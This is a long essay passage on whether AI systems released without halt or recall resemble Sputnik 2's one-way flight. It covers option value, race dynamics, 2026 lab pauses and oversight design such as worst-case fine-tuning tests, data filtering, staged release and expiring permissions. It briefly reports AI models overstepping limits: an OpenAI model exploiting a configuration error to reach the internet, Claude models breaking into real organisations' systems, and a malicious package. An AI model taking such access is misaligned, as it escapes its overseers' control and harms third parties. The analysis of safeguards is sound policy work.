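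Real tests fall somewhere in between. Suppose a test during the wait catches a share *q* of faulty systems and never raises a false alarm. Waiting and then releasing whatever passes is worth 9 − 15(1 − *q*) = 15*q* − 6, which exceeds the 4 from an immediate irrevocable release only if *q* is above two thirds. A test that catches half the faults makes waiting worth only 1.5, whereas monitoring that catches half of them after a recallable release made that release worth 11.5. The recallable release is worth so much more because the developer doesn't have to give up the first period's benefit to learn whether the system is faulty. This advantage also depends on the harm coming after the first period, since a recall at the end of that period would not prevent harm that had already occurred.

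*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) separates two quantities that economists call "option value". The quasi-option value is what learning is worth to someone who has already chosen to wait, which in the example is 9 − 0 = 9. The version common in finance is the net value of waiting instead of acting now, given that waiting brings knowledge, which is 9 − 4 = 5. Only the second figure determines whether the developer should wait. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) treats the decision as a trade-off between the cost of waiting and its benefit. In the example, the developer gives up 10 by waiting and avoids an expected loss of 15.

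The example is an all-or-nothing choice whose benefits simply add up, and the theory is cleanest in such cases. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some standard conclusions need changing when people can develop a little at a time, as an AI developer can by admitting a few users first. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the preference for keeping options open holds more widely than economists had recognised, but can fail when people are very unwilling to accept less benefit in one period for more in another.

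### What a delay can teach

The case for delay therefore depends on what people can learn by waiting, and waiting may not reveal some of a technology's effects. David Collingridge described this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they can't foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are plain, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a British royal commission in the early days of the motor car thought the car's most serious problem was dust from untarred roads.

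The commission would have learned little about suburbs and traffic jams from another year of deliberation, because those came from millions of people owning cars. Collingridge concluded that people should rely less on forecasts and prefer technologies that they can easily correct when the forecasts are wrong. In the worked example, that would mean putting effort into monitoring and recall, because waiting doesn't help if it reveals nothing.

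AI developers can learn some things before release. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a compulsory test period. A developer would file a fingerprint of each new model's weights with an auditor, then use the model only for safety testing for a fixed number of days. The period would start at ten days and might rise to ninety, because more capable models have problems that take longer to surface. Such problems can appear when many agents work together, when a model keeps a memory between tasks, or when a task runs for longer than a ten-day test can cover.

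Other problems appear only when the public uses a system. By the time Microsoft announced that people were misusing VibeVoice, someone else had copied the weights. If the company had first offered the model on its own servers, it might have seen the same misuse while it could still withdraw the model. However, people might have behaved better knowing that Microsoft could log their requests.

In the worked example, suppose the developer hosts the system for the first period and publishes the weights in the second only if it finds no fault. If hosting reliably reveals faults, this sequence is worth 19, the same as a perfect recall. If hosting gives no information about faults, the developer can still switch the system off after the first period and keep the 10 gained by then. Both are better than publishing immediately, which is worth 4. These values assume that a hosted system is as useful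 as an open one, but someone who needs open weights to keep medical records in the building gets no benefit from a hosted trial.

### Delay can be irreversible too

Waiting also has irreversible consequences. A patient who dies while a useful system is still being tested loses as much as one harmed by a faulty system. The first period's benefit is lost permanently, and in some cases it may be large. If it were more than 15 units instead of 10, an immediate irrevocable release would be better than waiting, even if the wait revealed every fault.

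Anthropic's chief executive makes an argument of this kind about AI development as a whole. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he thinks companies can build it safely, and he expects it to bring great benefits in medicine and science. The concern about authoritarian states fits the objection best, because a country that loses its lead may be unable to regain it.

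In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replies on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek a deal with China on slowing down. If China refused and was determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing. He thinks it will take many years to learn how to make superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) safe with high confidence. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he doubts that a slowdown in one country can reduce the risk enough.

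Both men accept that time is valuable, but they disagree about how much people would learn in a year or two and whether others would use that time to overtake. The objection is strong against a long delay by one country or company but weaker against a short one, because a developer that is waiting can change its mind on any day and lose only the time it has waited, while a developer that has published weights cannot undo the release. In urgent cases, annawang's proposal lets the auditor approve early use of a particular model, such as a patched one needed to counter a model that is already doing harm.

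### The race model

A developer may know that a delay would be worthwhile but decide against it for fear that a rival will get ahead. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model a version of this problem mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013).

In their model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability, drawn at random between 0 and a number μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. A team that chooses 0.8 and wins has a 20 per cent chance of causing one.

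Every team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its own safety level alone. When the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of μ/(*ne*), up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and both μ and *e* set at 1, each team's safety level is one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. If the two teams' enmity, *e*, falls by half, both choose full safety and the risk disappears. A larger μ also lowers the risk, because it makes skill matter more than cutting corners.

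Disaster becomes more likely when the teams know one another's position. If the leading team is ahead in capability by Δ and takes too many precautions, the runner-up will cut its own safety to overtake. The highest level of safety the leader can choose without provoking this is Δ/*e*, so teams that know they are almost level take almost no precautions. With μ and *e* at 1, two teams are on average a third apart, and knowing each other's position raises the average chance of disaster from one half to two thirds.

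These results follow from the strong assumptions that one team wins everything at a single moment and that a disaster is final. The teams choose their level of safety once and can't make agreements. Nobody can notice a fault after release and recall the system, so every release is irrevocable in the terms of the worked example. Safety work in the model only slows a team down, whereas a real company may lose customers if its product is unsafe. The model also gives competition no benefits. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) credits competition with driving progress, giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power.

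People inside the companies report the pressure at the centre of the model. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI developers signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow the whole field deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They wanted "the option to buy time", not an immediate delay. The statement supports the idea that rivalry discourages caution, but it doesn't show how large the effect is.

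### AI schedules in 2025 and 2026

The best-known evidence of hurried testing is an April 2025 Financial Times report about OpenAI. *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025) reports that the company cut the time for safety tests from months to days. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, GPT-4 had six months of testing, while testers of newer models sometimes had less than a week.

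The newspaper reported that testing had become less thorough as well as faster. It cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Faster tests needn't be worse, since computers can run many of them, but if these people were right, the company was learning less before each release. In the worked example, the value of waiting falls from 6 to 1.5 when the test catches half of faults instead of 80 per cent. The report covered only one company, though, and did not name its sources.

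Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis. A short gap between releases leaves less time to learn from the public's use of one model before the next arrives. It doesn't prove that each model was tested only briefly, because a large company can prepare several at once.

Some developers have also slowed down. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described new safeguards that were affecting the pace of its work. It cited the intrusion into Hugging Face's systems and early signs that OpenAI's upcoming Astra model might reach "Critical", a threshold for dangerous hacking ability in the company's own safety framework. In September, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company paused training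 of its most capable models. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported on 24 October that training had restarted, so the pause lasted less than two months.

Amodei wrote on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training on general data, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary, according to Lotz (2026), in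 *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

Outsiders can't easily check how much Anthropic gave up. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably come forward if the company had deceived people about so public a promise, but neither reader offered evidence.

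### What the delays achieve

The AI Futures Project's modelling suggests that Anthropic's six-week delay will postpone dangerous AI abilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic has delayed one training run but not the rest of its research. Its staff can keep developing better methods and use them when the run begins.

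Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each new leading model before using it for research on making future models more capable. This wait has a larger effect in the forecasting model because it recurs with every generation. Lifland estimates that, if Anthropic kept it up as AI took over more of the research, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for a future law would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

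Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, also used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that researchers lose little during each wait because they keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly behind. The two analyses roughly agree, but any mistake in the forecasting model would affect both. Lifland also stresses that the medians come from wide ranges.

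These figures measure how far a delay postpones dangerous abilities, but not what a company learns or repairs in the meantime, which gives the delay its option value. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay could be well worth it even if every milestone arrives on its original date, because a developer can't recall a stolen model. If the weights are no safer by January, the delay will have done little more than postpone those abilities by two or three days.

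The delays are consistent with the race model, even though companies under strong competitive pressure have slowed down without waiting for their rivals. In the model, a leader can use part of its lead to work on safety, and six weeks is well within the few months that Amodei says separate the companies. A delay long enough for a developer to lose its place would be a harder test of the model.

### Whether haste explains missing recall

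Nobody can recall an open-weight model because the purpose of releasing it is to put copies beyond the developer's reach. Another year of testing before the release would not change this, so haste is not the cause.

With more time before release, a developer might find a dangerous ability and decide to remove it or keep the model on its own servers. Z.ai shared GLM-5.3 with security partners before the weights became public, which gave the company a chance to find a reason not to publish. The delay would not allow the company to recall the model after publication, just as a later launch date in 1957 would not have given Sputnik 2 a way to return to Earth.

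Haste is a more plausible cause when thieves take a model's weights. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's security and alignment had been below the standard it wanted for its next generation of models. A company that trained such a model on schedule anyway would create a more valuable target for theft without protecting it any better. Still, there is no sign that a rushed schedule caused the leaks of Meta's and Mistral's models.

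The developer of a hosted model can recall it from the first day, however rushed the release, but a tight schedule can leave the developer without the monitoring to know when it should. In the worked example, a developer that has a perfect off switch but notices none of the faults gets 10 + 9 − 15 = 4 if it keeps the system running, the same as it would get from an irrevocable release. Similarly, nobody was watching Anthropic's hacking tests closely enough to halt them. It is not publicly known whether the staff were short of time. A few more weeks of preparation could have fixed faults like the misconfigured test environment and the lack of supervision, but would not allow a developer to recall weights it had chosen to publish.

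## Whether the comparison between Sputnik 2 and AI deployment holds

Someone who thinks the flight of Sputnik 2 teaches a lesson about AI needs an argument along these lines:

1. Sputnik 2 flew without a means of return because of a political deadline.
2. The lack of a return caused a harm that the builders could have avoided.
3. Developers deploy some AI systems without halt or recall under similar pressure.
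4. The features that made the first decision wrong are present in the second.
5. So such deployments are wrong, or they need safeguards that Sputnik 2 lacked.

The first three premises are factual claims, and none is quite right as stated. The comparison depends mostly on the fourth, which assumes that sending Laika was wrong. People have disputed that since the week of the launch.

### The deadline and the missing return

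A few more months would not have given scientists a way to bring Laika back, because nobody recovered anything from orbit until August 1960. The first premise repeats the popular version of the story, found for example in The Moscow Times, that scientists had not yet developed the means to return her craft because of the rush.

The anniversary explains why Sputnik 2 flew when it did, before a return was possible, but it doesn't explain why the craft carried a dog. Korolev could probably have met the date with the spare Sputnik 1 sphere. An accurate premise would say that the builders chose to put a dog on a flight timed to an anniversary, knowing that they could not bring her back.

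The cause of Laika's death is a problem for the second premise. She overheated within hours, so a capsule that returned after a day would have brought back a dead dog. Still, her death was already certain because the capsule could not return. Likewise, someone who sends a traveller into the desert without enough water to get back has condemned him to death, even if a snakebite kills him before thirst does.

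The builders had expected Laika to run out of oxygen after seven days and die painlessly within 15 seconds, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Sad, Sad Story of Laika, the Space Dog*. That was probably optimistic, since the air in a sealed cabin usually goes bad gradually. Laika suffered two harms, a death that the builders had accepted and severe heat that they had not. A better-tested cabin might have spared her the heat, but only leaving her on the ground would have prevented both.

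The overheating of Laika's cabin resembles AI deployment more closely than her planned death does. Oleg Gazenko, who trained Laika, said fifty years later that he had known the cabin was getting hotter in the first hours and had guessed that she was dead, according to RFE/RL's *Trailblazing Canine Cosmonaut Remembered* (2007). If he remembered correctly, at least one person on the ground knew of the problem but could not fix it. A developer that discovers a dangerous fault in a model after publishing the weights is in much the same position. Laika's planned death has no counterpart in AI, because developers do not release models knowing that a particular individual will die.

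### Protest, defence and regret

More than fifty angry callers had telephoned to complain before the BBC's announcer finished reading the Soviet bulletin, according to Time's *The She-Hound of Heaven*. The Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals gave callers the Soviet embassy's number. The National Canine Defence League asked the country to observe a daily silence at 11 a.m., and the League Against Cruel Sports expressed its "horror and contempt". In New York, dog owners attached protest signs to their pets and marched outside the United Nations, Smithsonian magazine reports.

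Public protests could not help Laika. The Soviet Union announced the flight only after launch, and she was almost certainly dead by the first of the silences held for her. When users complained in August 2025 that OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o, the company restored it within days. Public objections can change what a developer does with a model it hosts, but the developer cannot recall weights it has already published, just as the Soviet Union could not bring Laika back from orbit.

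Yuri Modin, an official at the Soviet embassy in London, insisted that the flight was "for the benefit of humanity". *Pravda* replied by accusing the protesters of weeping over "pussy cats and doggies" after keeping quiet about Hiroshima, Nagasaki and colonial crimes in Kenya, according to The Press' *Protests About Space Dog* (1957). Confluence's *The Celebrity of Laika* quotes a similar argument by Esak Jeewanjee in the *Times of India*, where he asked why Western countries had ignored the protests of Japan and others against hydrogen-bomb tests.

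These replies do not justify the flight, because inconsistent critics can still be right. But the 1950s bomb tests in Jeewanjee's example resemble an irrecoverable AI release more closely than Sputnik 2 does, in that fallout drifts onto people who had no say in the test and nobody can gather it up again.

The more substantial defence is that the flight prepared the way for human spaceflight. The physiologist Vladimir Chernigovsky said that month that a dog had once more helped humans, by opening the way to Sputniks that could carry them "in safe conditions", the newspaper Press reported. Cathleen Lewis, a curator at the Smithsonian's air and space museum, still considers the animal flights essential, because nobody knew whether a person in orbit would be able to think and work. The astrophysicist Jonathan McDowell recalls in Inverse's *65 years ago, a street dog paved the way for human spaceflight*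 (2022) that some people speculated a living thing would die at once in weightlessness. Even the CIA called putting animals into space "a necessary step" towards human missions in its 1958 memorandum on the flight, according to RussianSpaceWeb.

These are good reasons to send an animal into orbit before a person, but much weaker reasons to send one in November 1957 with no way back. Laika's flight extended the evidence on weightlessness from a few minutes to a few hours, but the engineers had hoped for days, and researchers can learn far more from a dog that comes home. Nelson (2017), in *What the dogs did*, a history of the dogs' part in the Soviet programme, describes how researchers examined returning dogs' blood, behaviour and memory of learned tasks. After her fifth flight, a dog called Otvazhnaia had normal test results but was reluctant to leave her kennel, no longer played with the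 others, and recovered only gradually. Researchers could not have learned that by radio, and before sending a person they needed to know that travellers would come back physically and mentally healthy.

The flight's other results were mixed. The solar instrument sent back too few fragments for Soviet scientists to piece together the radiation belts around the Earth, which the American satellite Explorer 1 discovered a few months later. Laika's data did have a use the Soviets had not intended. In 1961 Duane Graveline, a US Air Force doctor, studied American recordings of her heartbeat and breathing and worked out how the Soviets measured a dog's blood pressure in flight, according to Discover's *Laika’s Lasting Gift to American Spaceflight*. This started his career in analysing Soviet space medicine, and he later helped develop a device for testing astronauts' hearts. But he learned more from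 her data about Soviet methods than about the effects of spaceflight, and he could have learned those methods from a dog on a return flight.

Kurt Caswell, who wrote a book about Laika, offered Inverse a different defence: she is better understood as a working dog than as a laboratory animal, and dogs also die in war and in search and rescue. But a rescue dog's handler hopes to bring it home, and Laika was the only dog in the Soviet flights whose handlers had no hope of her survival. Soviet dogs flew 71 times between 1951 and 1966, with 17 deaths, according to figures in Smithsonian magazine.

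The people around Laika were not callous. Nick Abadzis, who researched her story for a graphic novel, says in Air & Space's *Laika’s Tale* (2007) that they broke protocol by opening the capsule on the launch pad to give her water. Lapenkova reports that Adilya Kotovskaya, who had trained Laika, cried and asked her for forgiveness, but was still proud of the work sixty years later.

Gazenko's view was harsher. He said that "we did not learn enough from this mission" to justify the dog's death, and that "we shouldn't have done it". The American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL dates these remarks only to after the Soviet collapse, while The Sunday Post dates them to 1998. In 2007, at 88, he told RFE/RL that he still felt remorse but that the mission had, unfortunately, been necessary. People who quote his earlier remarks often leave this out.

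The two statements are hard to reconcile. Perhaps he meant in 2007 that some animal had to go first, and earlier that this flight had taught them too little. The earlier judgement depends on how the flight turned out, which nobody could know in October 1957. If the cabin had stayed cool for a week, he might have thought they learned enough to justify Laika's death. But the builders had rushed the cabin, so its failure was not simply bad luck.

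The case against the flight is stronger, and it does not depend on whether animal experiments are ever acceptable. The builders could have met their deadline without a dog and learned what they needed from a later flight that brought one back. Someone who thinks a dog's death matters very little will disagree, and will have no reason to accept the comparison with AI, because they see nothing wrong with the decision to send Laika.

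### Pressure on AI developers

The third premise combines the inability to recall a system with pressure to hurry, but the two seldom occur together in the known cases. The best evidence of hurried testing concerns OpenAI's hosted models, which the company can withdraw. Published weights cannot be recalled, whether or not their release was rushed.

Competition might also push companies to publish weights, for instance to win users from a rival that charges for access. This is plausible but needs evidence from particular releases. Competitive pressure is also less rigid than Khrushchev's fixed anniversary deadline, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both postponed training runs.

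The premise is easier to defend if it drops the claim about pressure and says only that some developers knowingly deploy AI systems where they cannot halt every copy or recall them. This correction makes the two cases more alike. A deadline does not explain why Laika could not be brought back in 1957 or why open weights cannot be recalled today. In both cases, the people in charge knew this beforehand and went ahead.

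### How the cases differ

The fourth premise is the hardest to defend because the two situations are so different. Some differences weaken the comparison, but most make the AI case more serious.

| | Sputnik 2 | A model with published weights | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm | The passenger | Often outsiders | AI case more serious |
| Number | One craft | Any number of copies | AI case more serious |
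| Behaviour | Passive | Users can alter it and give it new tasks | AI case more serious |
| End | Burned up after 162 days | No natural end | AI case more serious |
| Safer alternative | No means of return existed | The developer could host the model | AI case more serious |
| Certainty | Death certain | Harm uncertain | Weaker comparison |
| Benefit | Prestige and a few hours of data | Useful to many people | Weaker comparison |

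Sputnik 2 posed a small risk to people on the ground, because nearly eight tonnes of metal fell uncontrolled and pieces might have survived re-entry. That risk ended in April 1958. By contrast, a fraudster who uses a published AI model to imitate someone's voice harms a person who may never have heard of the model, and other fraudsters can use the same file years later.

The more copies of a model there are, the more likely it is that at least one will contribute to a serious harm. If each copy independently has a probability *p* of doing so, the chance that at least one of *n* copies does is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is one in 100,000, a single copy poses little risk, but the chance is 63 per cent with 100,000 copies and 95 per cent with 300,000. These figures are invented, and real misuse isn't independent, since criminals learn from one another. But they show why a developer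 cannot judge a release by how a typical user will behave.

The best objection to the comparison is the difference in certainty. Laika's handlers knew that she would die, whereas an AI developer usually expects its model to do no serious harm. Most people judge exposing many people to a small risk much less severely than deliberately sacrificing one individual. If enough copies of a model are in use, some harm may become nearly as predictable as Laika's death, although nobody can say who will suffer it. Even that would not make the release wrong, since carmakers also sell cars knowing that people will die in them.

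A carmaker can recall a faulty model for repair, which is valuable because it may not discover the fault until after the cars are sold. Laika's handlers already knew that she would die, so a means of recall could not have had this kind of value for them. An AI developer may learn a month after release that its model has a dangerous ability, and a means of recall would let it act on that discovery. The developer's uncertainty therefore makes the release less blameworthy than Laika's flight, but it also strengthens the reason to keep a means of recall.

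Korolev could not have chosen a return capsule, because none existed, whereas a developer can usually keep a model on its own servers. This makes publishing a model's weights harder to justify than Laika's one-way flight. However, publishing also has benefits that hosting does not, such as privacy and independence from the supplier, which make it easier to justify. Fixing Laika's cabin to a spent rocket saved weight and work, but bringing her back would not have deprived anyone of the flight's benefits.

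So the fourth premise is false if it means that publishing weights repeats the wrong done to Laika, because nobody who publishes weights is planning a death. The two decisions are alike in a narrower way. In both, the people in charge gave up the ability to respond before they knew what would go wrong, and someone with no say in the decision could be harmed as a result.

### Consent

Laika could not agree to the flight because she could not understand it. Nelson writes that the dogs did not share the researchers' goals and that all of them struggled to escape when first shut in the small training cell. The dogs that adapted stayed in the programme.

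Nelson also argues that the dogs were more than equipment. They sought out people's company, and some appeared to cooperate. Roman Baevsky, who implanted sensors in them, remembered a dog called Lisichka jumping onto the examining table and raising a paw for the electrode. Nelson suggests that Lisichka might be called a "significantly unfree" partner, a phrase from the scholar Donna Haraway. The phrase fits because a dog can trust a doctor without agreeing to ride a rocket. Lisichka died when her rocket exploded in July 1960.

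A dog's good behaviour could count against her. Chernigovsky said the researchers had chosen Laika because she was calm and easier to train. According to Smithsonian magazine, her backup, Albina, was rumoured to have done better in the tests, but she had recently had puppies and her keepers had apparently grown fond of her.

Lady Munnings, the wife of a well-known painter, demanded that the Soviets send child murderers instead of dogs. According to Time magazine, Alan Nunn May, a physicist who had been to prison for spying, responded that he "would gladly have gone up in the Sputnik" for science. Laika had no choice about going, and neither would Lady Munnings's prisoners. If May meant what he said, he would have gone willingly, so his flight would have raised a different moral question from Laika's even if he had died in the same way.

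People who use AI have usually made some choice, though often without knowing much about the risks. People who don't use it but are affected by it may have made none. When Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during Anthropic's tests, those organisations, like Laika, had no say beforehand in whether to take part. Unlike Laika, they could object afterwards, go to court and press for new laws. These remedies are valuable, but they mostly come after the damage, and a court in one country has little power over copies of a model in another.

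Requiring consent from everyone a technology might harm would be unreasonable, since nobody could then sell a car or open an airport. Societies generally accept such risks if they are small and if someone has the duty and the power to act when they prove larger than expected. A developer that publishes a model's weights has given up much of its power to act, though it may still feel a duty to do so.

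### The argument that survives

With these corrections, the argument becomes:

1. Sputnik 2's builders put a dog into orbit knowing that they could not bring her back.
2. This made her death certain, and when the cabin overheated, nobody could help her. The builders could have avoided both harms by leaving her on the ground.
3. Some AI developers publish weights knowing that they will be unable to halt every copy or recall the model, although they could host it instead.
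4. In both cases, the people in charge give up the means to respond to faults they have not yet found, and others who had no say may bear the consequences.
5. So a developer that gives up halt and recall needs a stronger justification than one that keeps them, and the justification must be stronger still if the model could do more harm to outsiders.

This conclusion is more modest than the original one because it does not make every open-weight release wrong. A developer can easily justify publishing a model that turns speech into text, but would have a harder time justifying one that can break into company networks. The developer would need to consider the harm from all the copies for as long as people keep them, and explain why a hosted model would not provide most of the same benefit. It could still argue that the model adds little to the risk from models already public, although small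 additions accumulate.

Laika's flight is a test of the principle in the fourth step. Sputnik 2's builders were skilled, mostly kind to the dog and working towards human spaceflight, yet many people still think they needed a better reason to send her where no one could help. The flight is not evidence of how dangerous any AI model is, and a critic could accept the last three steps without having heard of Laika.

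The argument mostly does not apply to hosted models, because their developers can stop them. But that ability does not protect anyone while no one is monitoring the model, as in Anthropic's hacking tests.

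## Designing oversight for a system that cannot be called back

A developer that may be unable to stop a system later has to learn more about it before release and rely more on protections that other people control. Several ordinary safeguards, such as monitoring and expiring passwords, work well for a hosted agent but protect hardly anyone once strangers can run their own copies.

### Testing what others could make of the model

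Safety tests usually examine the version of a model that the developer plans to release, which has been trained to refuse dangerous requests. This is not enough when the weights are open, because anyone can fine-tune the model until it stops refusing. The developer also needs to test the most dangerous version that someone else could make.

OpenAI tried to do this in 2025 before it published gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight language models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers played the part of an attacker with technical skill and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the larger model for complying with unsafe requests, until it refused almost none of them and was still about as capable as before. Then they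 trained it further in biology and hacking, two fields where misuse could do severe harm. They gave it a web browser and specialist questions to practise on for biology, and 264 puzzles from security competitions for hacking.

They compared the result with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had placed below the "High" danger level in its safety framework. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give a novice real help in creating a known biological threat. The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit group, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and three to five points above the Chinese open model DeepSeek R1. The extra hacking practice made little difference. The modified model still did worse than o3, and neither could get through the simulated computer networks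 without hints.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety advisory group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High capability in either field even after this training. OpenAI then released the weights.

A study like this shows the worst its own attackers could do, and others may be able to do worse. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited, their tools were simple and most of their tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. They also did not give the rival open models the same extra training, so those models may be more dangerous than their scores suggest. Published weights do not change, but the software and training methods people use with them improve, so a result from August 2025 is weak evidence about what someone could do with the same weights in 2027.

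Because a developer can do little about a model after releasing it openly, Wallace and colleagues gave more weight than OpenAI previously had to how much gpt-oss would add to the danger from existing models. They judged that it would add little, but warned developers to consider the total danger as well, because small additions accumulate.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

If attackers can remove a model's refusals, a developer can try to keep the model from learning dangerous information. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Some models learned from ordinary text, and others from text filtered to remove biology related to biological threats.

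The stricter filter dropped every document containing two or more terms from a list, which removed about eight per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version passed the flagged documents from the final stage to a small AI classifier, which kept the ones it judged harmless. The filtering used less than one per cent as much computing power as the training.

The researchers tested the models with published questions about harmless biology related to biological threats. The filtered models did about as well as guessing when they could not compare the possible answers side by side. Their scores on other subjects did not fall. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. Safeguards that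 developers add after training had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

However, a filtered model can still use information it is given. The filtered models did well when a question came with a passage containing the answer, so an agent with a search tool might find what its training left out. The researchers could reduce this problem by adding circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics, but nothing they tried withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. They point out that a person with the same search tool could look up the information themselves, so the model may add little danger in that case.

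O'Brien and colleagues also concede that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone equipped to run a hundred could cheaply run thousands. They think good training data would be harder for an attacker to get. The harmless set they used cost more than $200,000 to make. Their models were small and well behind the open models of the time, and the team tested knowledge with multiple-choice questions, so the result may not hold for a large agent that carries out long tasks.

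OpenAI had tried a milder form of filtering on gpt-oss by cutting several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect when they compared it with a similar hosted model trained without the cut. The two findings may be compatible, because a model can still learn a lot from half of a large dataset.

Filtering is also a less promising defence against hacking. The modified gpt-oss failed at hacking mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up on good approaches. Any developer of agents wants to fix those weaknesses. Developers could hardly remove programming from the training data, though they could remove lists of known security flaws.

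### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, a developer first hosts the system on its own servers, initially for a few testers and then for the public, and only then considers publishing the weights. It can reverse every step except publication. In the worked example of the developer with a possibly faulty system, hosting first was worth as much as a perfect recall, provided that any fault appeared during the hosted period.

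The developer should write down the conditions for publication before the trial starts, because by the end it will have customers waiting and perhaps a rival that has already published. It should specify what it will measure, what result would stop the release and who decides. OpenAI came close to this with gpt-oss. Its framework had defined the High capability threshold beforehand, and a named group reviewed the tests, but that group was part of the company that wanted to release the model.

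The conditions for hosting a model can be looser than the conditions for publishing its weights. A few weeks before it released gpt-oss, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, a hosted product that it treated as High capability in biology as a precaution. OpenAI could launch it because a hosted model's developer can filter requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the product.

A hosted trial shows how people use the system with its safeguards on. It reveals little about what they would do after removing them, so the developer still has to test modified versions. If testers receive the weights themselves, a leak could turn the trial into a public release, as happened with Meta's LLaMA.

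Nobody has tested how well staging works by comparing similar models published after trials of different lengths. The case for staging rests on the option value of waiting and on episodes like Microsoft's failed withdrawal of VibeVoice.

### Permission that runs out

An operator can set an agent to halt unless somebody renews its permission, so that it stops even if the operator loses contact or forgets about it.

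An agent that books travel needs a credential, a string of characters that proves to an airline's server that the agent may act for a customer. The agent's operator can set each credential to expire after an hour. Similarly, when a computing lease ends, the cloud company switches off the leased machines unless the operator has extended the term. Software with a time-limited licence checks that the licence has not expired before it runs.

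Credentials and leases constrain a hosted agent because someone else enforces them. The airline's server rejects an expired credential whatever the agent does. A licence check on the user's own machine is much weaker, because a user who controls the machine can delete it.

For the same reason, expiry barely affects freely copied weights. They contain no clock, so any date check has to sit in the software around them. The volunteers who restored VibeVoice's missing code could just as easily have removed such a check. Someone who runs the model on their own computer doesn't need a lease either.

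A copied agent still needs logins for outside services, and a large model may need rented hardware, so letting those logins or rentals expire can hinder some users. According to an analysis published by the California State Assembly, an earlier version of a 2024 bill would have made use of this dependence by requiring companies that run large computing clusters to identify their customers and be able to shut down machines that were training an advanced model. The requirement would have affected people who rent computers where California law applies, but not people who own their computers or rent them elsewhere.

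Choosing how long permission should last is difficult. If a fault is equally likely to appear at any moment and the next renewal check catches it, the faulty agent runs for half the term on average, or twelve hours with daily renewal. Claude Mythos 5's malicious package did its damage within about an hour, so a daily check would probably have come too late.

But frequent renewals create more chances for a false lapse. Suppose each renewal works 99.9 per cent of the time and failures are independent. With daily renewals, the chance of at least one false lapse in a year is 1 − 0.999<sup>365</sup>, or 31 per cent. With hourly renewals, the operator should expect about nine false lapses a year.

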